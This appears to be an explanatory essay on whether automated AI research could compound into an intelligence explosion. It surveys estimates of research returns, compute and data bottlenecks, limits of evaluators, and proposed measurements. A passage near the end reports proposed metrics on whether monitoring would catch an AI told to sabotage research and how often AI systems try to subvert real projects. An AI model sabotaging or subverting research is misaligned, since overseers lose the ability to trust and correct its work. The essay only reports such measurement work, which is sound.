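People still do most AI research, so we can estimate $r$ now by comparing how fast their effort has grown with how fast algorithms have improved. Forethought brings together several such estimates by the research group Epoch AI. For computer vision, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated an $r$ of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

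The other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by reward), 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles called satisfiability problems. Only chess falls below 1. These fields are not closely related to language models, though, and Forethought gives them less weight than vision.

Forethought then makes two adjustments that matter more than the differences between fields. First, most of the estimates cover only the efficiency of training. They leave out improvements that developers add after training, and new abilities that the old methods could not have produced with any amount of compute. Forethought thinks each of these could increase $r$ by up to a factor of two, so it raises its best guess to between 1 and 4. Second, all this progress happened while researchers were getting more and more computing power for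 experiments, so Forethought lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware is fixed.

That range extends well below and well above 1, and the adjustments that produce it are informed guesses. Forethought also expects $r$ to reach zero eventually, when the software is as good as a given set of chips allows. It sees no reason to expect the first AI able to automate research to be close to that limit.

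Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill tried to improve on these numbers in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, and concluded that the existing data could not settle the question. Measuring effort by the number of published papers, they estimated $r$ at 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The 90% range for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1, which taken at face value supports an explosion.

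Ho and Whitfill did not take this estimate at face value, because a count of language papers misses relevant work in other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on residual connections, which came out of work on vision. They therefore tried a second measure, which combined the growth of OpenAI's staff with the growth of its compute. It gives an $r$ of just under 1, but it leaves out everything OpenAI learned from academics. The data on results are no better, since for language models there is only an average rate of improvement, and the calculation has to assume that progress was constant.

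They also have a more basic doubt about the model. Jones wrote it for economies that grow by a few per cent a year, while an intelligence explosion would multiply research effort by orders of magnitude. The equation allows any amount of progress in five minutes if there are enough researchers, but real researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and does not grow, adding AI researchers increases only the remaining third. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this divides all their estimates by three, leaving them all below 1. This adjustment depends on how well researchers can make up for missing compute, which is also disputed.

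They propose experiments instead of more statistics on old data:

- Train models with old and new algorithms on old and new datasets, to find out how much "algorithmic" progress is really better data.
- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers.
- Test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, a laboratory can learn a lot from cheap experiments.

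The random budgets seem the most useful of these because they would separate the contribution of people from that of machines, which past data cannot do. Ho and Whitfill admit that a test at the largest scale would cost as much as a frontier training run, so few organisations could afford it.

### More researchers or better ones

Ho and Whitfill also object that the models treat an intelligence explosion as a growing number of AIs, when most people imagine AIs getting smarter. Endless copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would not do much research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this difference. In the Jones equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who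 led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His model has two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people hold up the research. The AI workforce never grows if only capability improves, because the same compute has to cover more tasks. Acceleration requires both to improve, and each has its own version of $r$ that must exceed 1.

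Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by dividing the yearly growth in what a unit of compute can do by the yearly growth in laboratory staff, both on a logarithmic scale. The result is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. For capability, he starts from the time horizon measured by METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to better software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's test, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work left to people. His estimate of the return on capability is 3.45.

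Both conditions hold on these central figures, though the first barely does. When Tadepalli varies the inputs across their published ranges, both hold in 49% of simulations. He warns that the inputs are too rough to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. The more useful finding is that uncertainty about efficiency growth alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome. Estimates of that growth in his sources range from about 9% a year to more than threefold.

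In Tadepalli's model, people always do some share of the work, but progress can still accelerate if that share shrinks fast enough. So full automation is not necessary for acceleration, and it is not sufficient either. The model leaves out experimental compute, so it can't be used to answer Ho and Whitfill's point about waiting for experiments.

### A condition for today's laboratories

As long as people still do much of the research, effort does not rise in proportion to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues split the link between efficiency and effort into two steps. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, and a more capable model adds to research effort. They describe each step with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%.

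Let $\varepsilon_C$ be the percentage rise in capability when efficiency rises by 1%, and $\varepsilon_R$ the percentage rise in research effort when capability rises by 1%. A 1% rise in efficiency then adds $\varepsilon_R \times \varepsilon_C$ per cent to research effort. In the Jones equation, $R$ now behaves like $A^{\varepsilon_R \varepsilon_C}$, and the growth rate becomes $A^{\lambda \varepsilon_R \varepsilon_C - \beta}$. It rises with $A$ when the exponent is positive, which means when

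$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \varepsilon_R \times \varepsilon_C > 1$$

Progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs, such as staff or chips, if and only if the product of the returns to research ($r$), the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. When AI does all the research and effort rises in proportion to efficiency, the last two terms multiply to 1, so the condition is again that $r$ exceeds 1. They also model loops that run through revenue and chips, but they put numbers only on this core loop.

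They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one score. Past models gained about 4.5 ECI points for each doubling of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth the same, which gives a response of 6.5 in the units of their equation. The condition becomes

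$$1 \times \varepsilon_R \times 6.5 > 1$$

so $\varepsilon_R$ must be above about 0.15. One more ECI point has to add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from one to the other made its research 15% more productive.

No study measures this response directly, so the group makes a rough estimate from the recent past. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported producing four times as much with AI as without it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point ($1.09^{16} \approx 4$). This is below 15%, so on these figures the loop is not yet self-sustaining. Multiplying the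 three terms gives the loop a strength of 0.56, below the threshold of 1.

### How the calibration could mislead

The arithmetic is simple enough to redo with other inputs. Each row of the table changes one of them and keeps the rest.

| Change to the calibration | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
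| AI doubled productivity over the 16 points | 0.28 |
| The fourfold uplift applies to only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4 | 1.13 over the last 4 |

The growth rates for algorithmic efficiency all come from work that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The threefold figure covers pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in models up to 2023. One study estimates pretraining progress at 2.5-fold a year for the largest models. A 2026 estimate by Ho, which covers every stage of training, is tenfold, and that figure alone would move the loop past the threshold.

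The fourfold uplift is self-reported, and the group thinks it is very likely too high. It also comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa offers one independent check. He starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI, and argues that the uplift from coding agents is plausibly more than twofold. With a twofold uplift, the loop would have about a quarter of the strength it needs.

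Uplift also measures how much more a person gets done, but research depends on compute as well as people. If people's work accounts for a third of research effort and compute for the rest, making people four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, and the response falls from 9% per point to 3%.

But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the response has been rising. If the early models helped little and the later ones a lot, the current figure could be well above the average. The last row of the table shows an invented case that has the same fourfold total and passes the threshold. An average below 15% is therefore weak evidence about the next model.

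Cunningham and colleagues offer another way to estimate the response, using what laboratories spend. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, the share spent on running AI researchers shows how much those researchers contribute. The response is then that share multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which reflects how far a better model can replace more copies of a worse one. To reach the threshold, a laboratory would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI. With a multiplier of 0.15, even the whole budget would fall just short.

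No laboratory publishes the share of its research compute that goes to internal coding agents, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its share had grown 100-fold in six months. It must have started below 1%, so it may still be modest despite this growth.

That speed also causes trouble for the assumption that growth is steady. The ratio of the two growth rates equals $r$ only under that assumption. If AI suddenly increases research effort, efficiency takes time to catch up, and the ratio no longer measures the returns to research. The method is therefore less reliable during a sudden acceleration, when it is most needed.

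The calibration also combines people, AI and compute into a single quantity called research effort. This lets the group apply returns measured on human researchers to AI researchers. That would be misleading if AI found a different mix of improvements, such as many small efficiency gains in code but few new training methods.

Another assumption is that better algorithms are worth the same as more compute. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much algorithmic progress helps mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which rapid algorithmic progress alone would not cause an explosion in capability. In it, capability is training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. A laboratory with 100 units of each has a capability of 10,000. If AI researchers raise efficiency to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000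 until the laboratory buys more chips.

The group gives a reason to doubt that the problem is this bad. Companies may have found methods that suit large training runs because they kept making their runs larger. Researchers with a fixed number of chips would look for methods that work well on those chips, as academics with small budgets already do.

All these responses can change as AI improves. Even if the loop meets the condition today, it could speed up only until another part of the process becomes a bottleneck.

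The calibration shows fairly well which numbers matter, but it only weakly supports the claim that the loop is below the threshold, because plausible changes to a single input move the result from about a fifth of the threshold to somewhat above it.

### Where redesigning the process comes in

The term for how research effort responds to capability has the least evidence behind it. It is also the one that automating the design of AI development could change most directly.

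In a hypothetical laboratory, agents write the code for experiments, while people choose the experiments and review the results. The laboratory then hands agents one more task, such as writing up results, which frees enough staff time to raise research effort by 30%. This speeds up growth once, but it hardly changes how research effort responds to capability. When a better model arrives, research effort still rises by about 9% per ECI point, as it did before, because people are still choosing and reviewing at their own pace.

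A redesign can change the response. Suppose the laboratory lets agents decide which ideas deserve a full experiment, stop failing experiments, and check results on data they have not seen, so that only a few cases reach a person. A better model would then improve the choice of experiments as well as the code. If that raised the response from 9% to 18% per ECI point, and the group's other figures stayed the same, the loop would pass the threshold. The redesign would also overtake the one-off 30% gain within about three ECI points.

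A redesign could raise $r$ too. Parallel agents that share records of failed experiments would repeat each other less, which means a higher $\lambda$.

The two kinds of change overlap somewhat. Automating a task also raises the response a little, because the system doing the task improves with each new model. And many redesigns raise only the level, as did the gains in AIDE², where one agent rewrites another. To find a gain in response, one would have to put a stronger model into both the old agent and the new one and see whether the performance gap between them widened.

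Neither model fully accounts for this. Tadepalli treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only an efficiency gain on that task, and says his model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. Cunningham and colleagues leave for future work which tasks laboratories will automate as models improve, and how those choices will affect the response of research effort. Their calibration takes that response as given, although a laboratory that automates the design of its own research would be trying to raise it.

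## What could stop the gains from compounding

A laboratory that pushed its loop past the threshold might not stay there, because research could run short of people, chips, data or easy discoveries. The loop could also keep changes that are not real improvements.

### The work that people still do

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of work, and AI speeds up 90 of those hours tenfold. The 90 hours shrink to 9 and the other 10 don't change, so the project takes 19 hours and is about 5.3 times as fast. If AI speeds up the same 90 hours a hundredfold, the project takes 10.9 hours and is about 9.2 times as fast. Even if the 90 hours shrank to zero, the other 10 would remain, so speeding up that part alone can't make the project more than ten times as fast.

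Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor of $s$, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

which can never exceed $1/(1-p)$.

AI researcher Nathan Lambert applies the law to teams of agents in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. A researcher who directs three or four coding agents gets much more done. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Lambert expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments.

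A reader of Interconnects asked whether this friction is fixed or "just today's bottleneck". The tenfold ceiling applies only while people do a tenth of the work. If their share falls to 5%, the ceiling rises to twentyfold, and at 1% it rises to a hundredfold.

The ceiling also depends on how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others. Amdahl's law assumes that it can't. In Tadepalli's model, AI can partly compensate for scarce human work by doing more of its own, much as running extra trials might make up for choosing hastily what to try. With the degree of compensation he assumes, the ceiling is about 370 when people do a tenth of the tasks, and it rises about sixfold each time their share halves.

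His model also assumes that the human share keeps shrinking at the same rate relative to technology, however small it gets. This may overstate the pace of automation, because laboratories automate the easiest tasks first and the last few per cent could take years.

### Thinking harder on the same chips

Even if AI did all the thinking, it would still need chips to test its ideas. How much this matters depends on whether researchers and experimental compute are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if careful thought can replace trials, for example by finding a small experiment that answers the same question as a large one. If they are complements, each needs the other, and adding researchers without adding chips mainly makes the wait for chips longer.

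Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ (sigma). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs into research effort as follows:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $K$ is experimental compute, $L$ is the thinking done by people and AI, and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. With equal weights and fixed compute, multiplying the number of researchers by 100 raises research effort about 30-fold if $\sigma$ is 2. The increase approaches tenfold as $\sigma$ approaches 1. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, effort less than doubles, however many researchers are added.

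If $\sigma$ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is again that the returns to research exceed 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as they accumulate. But if they did, a fixed team of people could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. Ho and Whitfill's division of every estimate by three applies when $\sigma$ is exactly 1.

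To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu looked at what companies did as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If researchers and compute are good substitutes, companies should respond by using far more compute per researcher. In 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, compute per researcher rose by about 2.6% for every 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute. This gives a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which suggests that thinking can replace a good deal of compute.

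In another version of the model, research depends on the number of experiments near frontier scale, and the estimated $\sigma$ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a $\sigma$ of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

The results disagree because a unit of computing got cheaper while an experiment near the frontier got more expensive. Suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold. An experiment at any given fraction of frontier scale then costs ten times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute over this period. If they wanted raw computing, they were switching to an input that had become cheaper, as companies do when one input can substitute for another. If they wanted frontier-scale experiments, they were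 spending more on an input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The second version therefore treats the number of frontier-scale experiments as constant for a decade. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if it stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The first version's result is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, $\sigma$ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

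The best reply to the compute objection is that small experiments can stand in for large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from a run a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. But a fixed advantage of this kind raises research effort only once, and compute still limits it after that. For research to keep accelerating, AI would have to get steadily better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Laboratories currently find this hard. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

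### Methods that need larger training runs

A method can also help more in a large training run than in a small one, which creates a separate dependence on chips. A 2024 study estimated that better algorithms made language model pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

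The researchers first replaced the components of a small modern model with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes since the LSTM, the leading design for language before the transformer, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7. Even with allowances for untested improvements, such as better data, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

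Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. They extended these trends to the compute that a typical notable model used in 2023, which was less than the leading models used, and arrived at a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from just two changes: the move to transformers, and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data.

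What looks like a steady stream of discoveries may largely be one or two discoveries used in ever larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of growing transformers that all use the same design. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but it is twice as efficient as a plain transformer at both the start and the end.

If the number of chips stopped growing, this part of the progress would stop too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses an earlier version of the same estimates, calculates that at a fixed and fairly small scale, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. If we apply that ratio to Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the returns to research fall by nearly half, and the strength of the loop drops from 0.56 to about 0.3.

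A shortage of chips could also hide good ideas. A method that works better only at very large scale may look mediocre in every test a laboratory has enough chips to run, and might even perform worse than the old method in those tests.

However, the experiments were small. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), calls it "heroic" to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute, but still takes the result seriously. There may also be undiscovered methods that help a great deal at today's scale. Ho suspects that these are hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them. For this reason Ho leans against an explosion, but gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year.

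Forethought adds that dependence on scale could even make an explosion more likely. Each increase in compute may make previously useless methods useful. If laboratories built far more chips and then automated research, the automated researchers would start with many unexplored methods. The past rate of discovery at small scale would be a poor predictor of how fast they would work through them.

### Better algorithms or better data

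Larger training runs can't explain all of the recent progress. Ho notes that models kept improving in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause.

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, relying more on experience in the field than on measurement. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet it performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training also included a vast amount of artificial text resembling the tasks used to test models. Laboratories spend heavily on such material. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenue of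 around $1 billion.

If Millidge is right, a laboratory can't speed up progress simply by having more ideas about algorithms. It also has to pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write problems and show their reasoning, field by field. Millidge saw the need for so much of this work as a reason to expect advanced AI somewhat later.

Millidge also proposed testing whether data or design makes more difference by training old and new designs on old and new data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small version of this test with designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Most of the newer datasets were more careful selections from the same scrape of the web, and the gains from selecting from a fixed stock are limited.

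Gundlach and colleagues instead put the gain from data at threefold or less over a longer period, and call that figure highly uncertain. Part of the gap arises because they measured how well models predict text, whereas Patel and Han scored models on multiple-choice questions, where suitable data helps more. Patel and Han also warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good.

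A 2024 study by Ho and others is weak evidence for or against a data bottleneck. It attributed most progress to models learning as much from less data, and Cunningham and colleagues take this to imply that data will not run short. But Ho now considers the result consistent with Millidge's view too, because better data would also let a model learn as much from less. Ho adds that small changes to the analysis sometimes reversed the finding.

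Even if data is the main source of progress, AI may be able to produce it. Choosing a dataset largely means training small models on different selections and comparing them, which suits automated researchers. AI could also write new problems and build the simulated workplaces where models practise. One reader of Lambert's essay predicted a nearly endless supply of useful artificial data in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The supply is much less certain in fields where only an expert can tell a good answer from a plausible one.

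### When the easy gains run out

The growth models in the last section treat progress as a single number, so an easy improvement and a deep one count the same if they save the same compute. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, keep them apart. In their model, improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, though they find them slowly. AI agents are fast and cheap but reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left is

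$$q\,e^{-(v_H x_H + v_A x_A)} + (1-q)\,e^{-v_H x_H}$$

where $q$ is the share within the agents' reach, $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $v_H$ and $v_A$ are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can. If $q$ is 0.4 and people do nothing, 60% of the apples stay on the tree however much the laboratory spends on agents.

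Gains from repeated runs of AI agents do not easily add up. Cunningham and Shetty judged that in March 2026, agents could improve a well-studied algorithm by about as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Running the agents again would not produce the same gain, because they would already have found the easy improvements. People would then continue to improve the algorithm at the same proportional rate as before. Each new generation of AI therefore brings a one-time jump, whereas the standard models predict a lasting increase in the speed of progress.

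Evidence from early 2026 fits this fairly well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 of them helped, mostly by adjusting existing settings, for a total improvement of about 11%. In a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible, contestants had reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Two of the contributions made with AI saved roughly 1% each, by using faster library calls and combining two operations into one. Muon, a new training method that people invented, had saved 21%.

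These results show where the agents of that time stopped, but not how many more improvements were just beyond their reach. That number determines whether the self-improvement loop can run by itself.

In Cunningham and Shetty's model, taller agents can reach more apples, and when the apples are improvements to AI, picking them makes the next agent taller. Suppose an extra metre of reach brings 30 more apples within range, and each apple adds 2 centimetres to the next agent. The extra metre then adds 60 centimetres, which add another 36, and growth dies away after 2.5 metres in total, including the first. With 60 apples per metre, the first metre adds 1.2 metres and growth speeds up. Agents sustain their own improvement only where apples are dense enough that each extra metre of reach adds more than a metre to the next agent. Improvement could therefore sustain itself in one part of the tree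 but die away in another where apples are sparser.

The model leaves out that people's discoveries can open up new easy improvements for agents and that agents make people faster, both of which would help the loop. It also leaves out the cost of experiments, which would hurt it.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar result by looking at the parts of an AI system. They expect AI to improve some parts much more than others, which would produce temporary "growth spurts."

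Gains could stop compounding because the part being improved reaches its own limit. A kernel, for example, is a small program that carries out a particular calculation on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the chip's maximum efficiency, improving it can at most double its speed, however good the AI is at writing kernels.

Gains could also stop compounding because the parts of the process that AI has not improved come to dominate the cost. Suppose training a model costs $100 million, split evenly between two processes, and AI makes only one of them cheaper. A tenfold improvement cuts the total to $55 million. A second cuts it to $50.5 million, and further improvements can never bring it below $50 million. At the start, a 1% saving on the improving process reduces the total by 0.5%. After the second improvement, the same 1% saving reduces the total by only 0.01%, so the feedback loop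 is about fifty times weaker even though AI is as good as ever at its half of the job.

To keep the gains compounding, AI would have to start improving the other process too, just as it can take over more of people's work. A series of spurts in different parts could look like smooth acceleration from outside, as long as a new part always became improvable before gains from the last one ran out.

### What an evaluator cannot measure

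Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts where checking a result takes few resources. A laboratory can quickly time a program meant to run models more efficiently, but it may need a large training run to judge a new architecture.

Checking takes resources, and it also limits in principle what a self-improving loop can select for. The loop proposes changes and keeps those that score higher on its evaluator. If two versions of an agent get the same score, the loop can't select between them, even if one would be much better at choosing research problems. A longer search finds higher scores, but it still can't select for a quality that has no effect on the score. Unmeasured abilities may still improve by luck. For example, an AI trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything, but the loop would keep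 the discovery only if it also raised the score.

Noise in the scores can also make useless changes look like improvements. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 changes, none of which has any effect, and random error moves each score by about one point. The best-scoring change will probably appear about three points better than the original. Testing it again on new data would usually show that it doesn't help, but every extra test uses compute.

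Mistakes can build up over many rounds. If each round has a 2% chance of keeping a change that does hidden damage, the chance of at least one such change in 50 rounds is 64%. Later changes may come to depend on the damaged part, which makes the damage harder to undo. The risk is greater if the AI also writes its own tests, because a blind spot in one version can pass into the tests for the next.

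AI can help build better evaluators, but each new evaluator has to be shown to be better than the old one. Eventually that requires something outside the self-improvement loop, such as a proof checker, a finished training run or an expert's judgement. Checking how fast code runs takes moments, but evaluating a research programme may take a year, however capable the AI is.

The difference between a good score and a good model is central to what Lambert calls lossy self-improvement. He agrees that AI now helps to improve AI, but doubts whether the loop is closed, amplifies itself and stays efficient as it runs. Agents are good at improving one number, such as the error in predicting text, but a model with a lower error is not always more useful. The best researchers make many changes work together and watch many measures at once. Lambert thinks that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages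 of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in getting there without damaging other abilities. He also expects people to keep control of the largest budgets rather than let AI run billion-dollar experiments from start to finish. He predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

Lambert's account of the frictions is convincing, but it doesn't show that progress will be linear. A loop that loses half of each gain can still grow if the remaining half is large enough. To predict linear progress, we would need to know that the losses grow about as fast as the gains. Lambert gives reasons to expect growing losses, such as repetition among similar agents and the increasing complexity of the systems, but doesn't estimate how large the losses would be.

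### Which limits slow the loop and which cap it

A fixed share of human work caps research effort, as does a fixed stock of experimental chips if chips and researchers are complements. Neither caps how capable AI can become. If research could never go more than ten times as fast as now, the acceleration would end, but laboratories could still do ten years' worth of research in a year, with each advance harder to find than the last.

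A few limits cap what the loop can achieve with given resources. A kernel can't run faster than its chip allows, and filtering can't extract more from a dataset than it contains. If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, a fixed budget for training compute eventually caps capability too. Evaluators instead limit which abilities the loop can reliably improve, and the abilities they measure improve much faster than the rest.

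Most of the other obstacles only slow the loop. It takes time for people to hand over the remaining work, for experts to write new data, and for training runs to finish. These delays rule out the infinite growth that Ord doubts, but not very fast growth.

A cap also lasts only as long as its cause. More chips would relax both compute limits, although building them takes years and a software loop can't do it alone. Of these limits, experimental compute is the strongest candidate for stopping an acceleration early, because it would apply even if AI had taken over every intellectual task. Whether it would do so depends on an elasticity that researchers have so far estimated at both 2.58 and about zero.

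## What measurements would show compounding

Nobody yet knows which limit an AI research loop would hit first, so we would need measurements to tell whether its gains were compounding. Most figures that laboratories publish show that AI has made some part of the work faster, but gains compound only if that faster work leads to further gains.

### Three patterns that start the same way

Suppose a laboratory with constant staff and chips normally doubles its algorithmic efficiency each year. In the second year it hands much of its research to AI agents, and efficiency quadruples. The table gives three hypothetical continuations, where each number is the factor by which efficiency grows that year.

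| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Five years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off speed-up | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 |
| Steady faster rate | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 512 |
| Rate that keeps rising | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 32,768 |

In the one-off case, the agents work through a backlog of easy improvements, and progress then returns to its old pace. In the steady case, the agents stay as useful as they were in the second year. In the last case alone, each year's improvement makes the next year's larger. The steady case is also compound growth in the financial sense, but an intelligence explosion requires the growth rate itself to keep rising.

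The three rows are identical for the first two years. Even the third year might not separate them, because we would have to distinguish a twofold gain from a fourfold or eightfold one, and published estimates of recent efficiency growth range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. Real laboratories also keep adding people and chips, which can make a one-off speed-up look like a lasting one.

### Code, uplift and research led by AI

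*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, including test scores, staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, and the share of research spending that goes to compute. Four concern only oversight: whether monitoring would catch an AI told to sabotage research, how prone models are to misbehave, how many defects AI-generated work contains, and how often AI systems try to subvert real projects. Most of the others track how much of the work AI does, but a laboratory could automate much of its work without any compounding.

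The weakest sign of compounding is the share of code written by AI, measured in lines or accepted changes. A laboratory can count this from its own records, but the share rises whenever engineers would rather describe code than type it, whether or not the next model arrives sooner. It also can't go above 100%, however much better the agents become. And code can pass tests without being wanted. METR found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark.

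Chan and colleagues suggest taking a random sample of AI-written changes and recording how each was reviewed, what defects it contained and when anyone found them. If defects grew along with AI's share of the code, some of the new code would only be repairing the old. But AI's share of the code would rarely be strong evidence against compounding by itself. A fall in the share would suggest that engineers found the agents less useful, but a few AI-written changes might still matter more than all the rest.

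Uplift per researcher is closer to what we want to know. A laboratory can estimate it cheaply by asking its staff, though Chan and colleagues point out that people may overrate a new tool and then underrate it once they are used to it. People may also forget to count tasks that AI has taken over completely. A randomised trial avoids much of this error by giving the same research tasks to people alone, to AI alone and to people with AI. Such trials are expensive, and their results are hard to compare across years because the participants differ.

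A high uplift doesn't by itself show compounding. If successive models give uplifts of 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4, progress at best settles at a faster steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask for a trial that measures the benefit of *extra* capability. Some researchers could use the newest model and others the previous one, with no group working without AI. Their threshold of about 15% more research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have meant roughly a tenfold rise between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold rise. If the gain per point fell from one model to the next, that would count against compounding, even if uplift was still rising.

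Another measurement is the share of research that AI leads, which Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its compute. This share is more informative than the share of code AI writes, because choosing what to try is harder to automate than writing the code. But it depends on how the laboratory weights different pieces of work. If people lead 100 projects and AI leads 900, and each AI-led project contributes a hundredth as much as a human-led one, then AI leads 90% of the projects but produces about 8% of the progress.

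Several of Chan and colleagues' metrics would help check such a figure. After each major decision, such as launching a training run, a laboratory could ask staff whether AI had proposed the options or only drafted the memo. It could also use software to log how much time researchers spend directing agents, and publish a list of what agents may do without approval. The number of researchers is a less reliable guide than it seems. People become more valuable as long as they do the work that AI can't, so headcount could rise almost until automation is complete.

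If AI led a growing share of research while overall progress stayed at the same pace, that would count against compounding. To detect this, a laboratory needs to know both the share of research that AI leads and what that research achieves.

### What the same money buys

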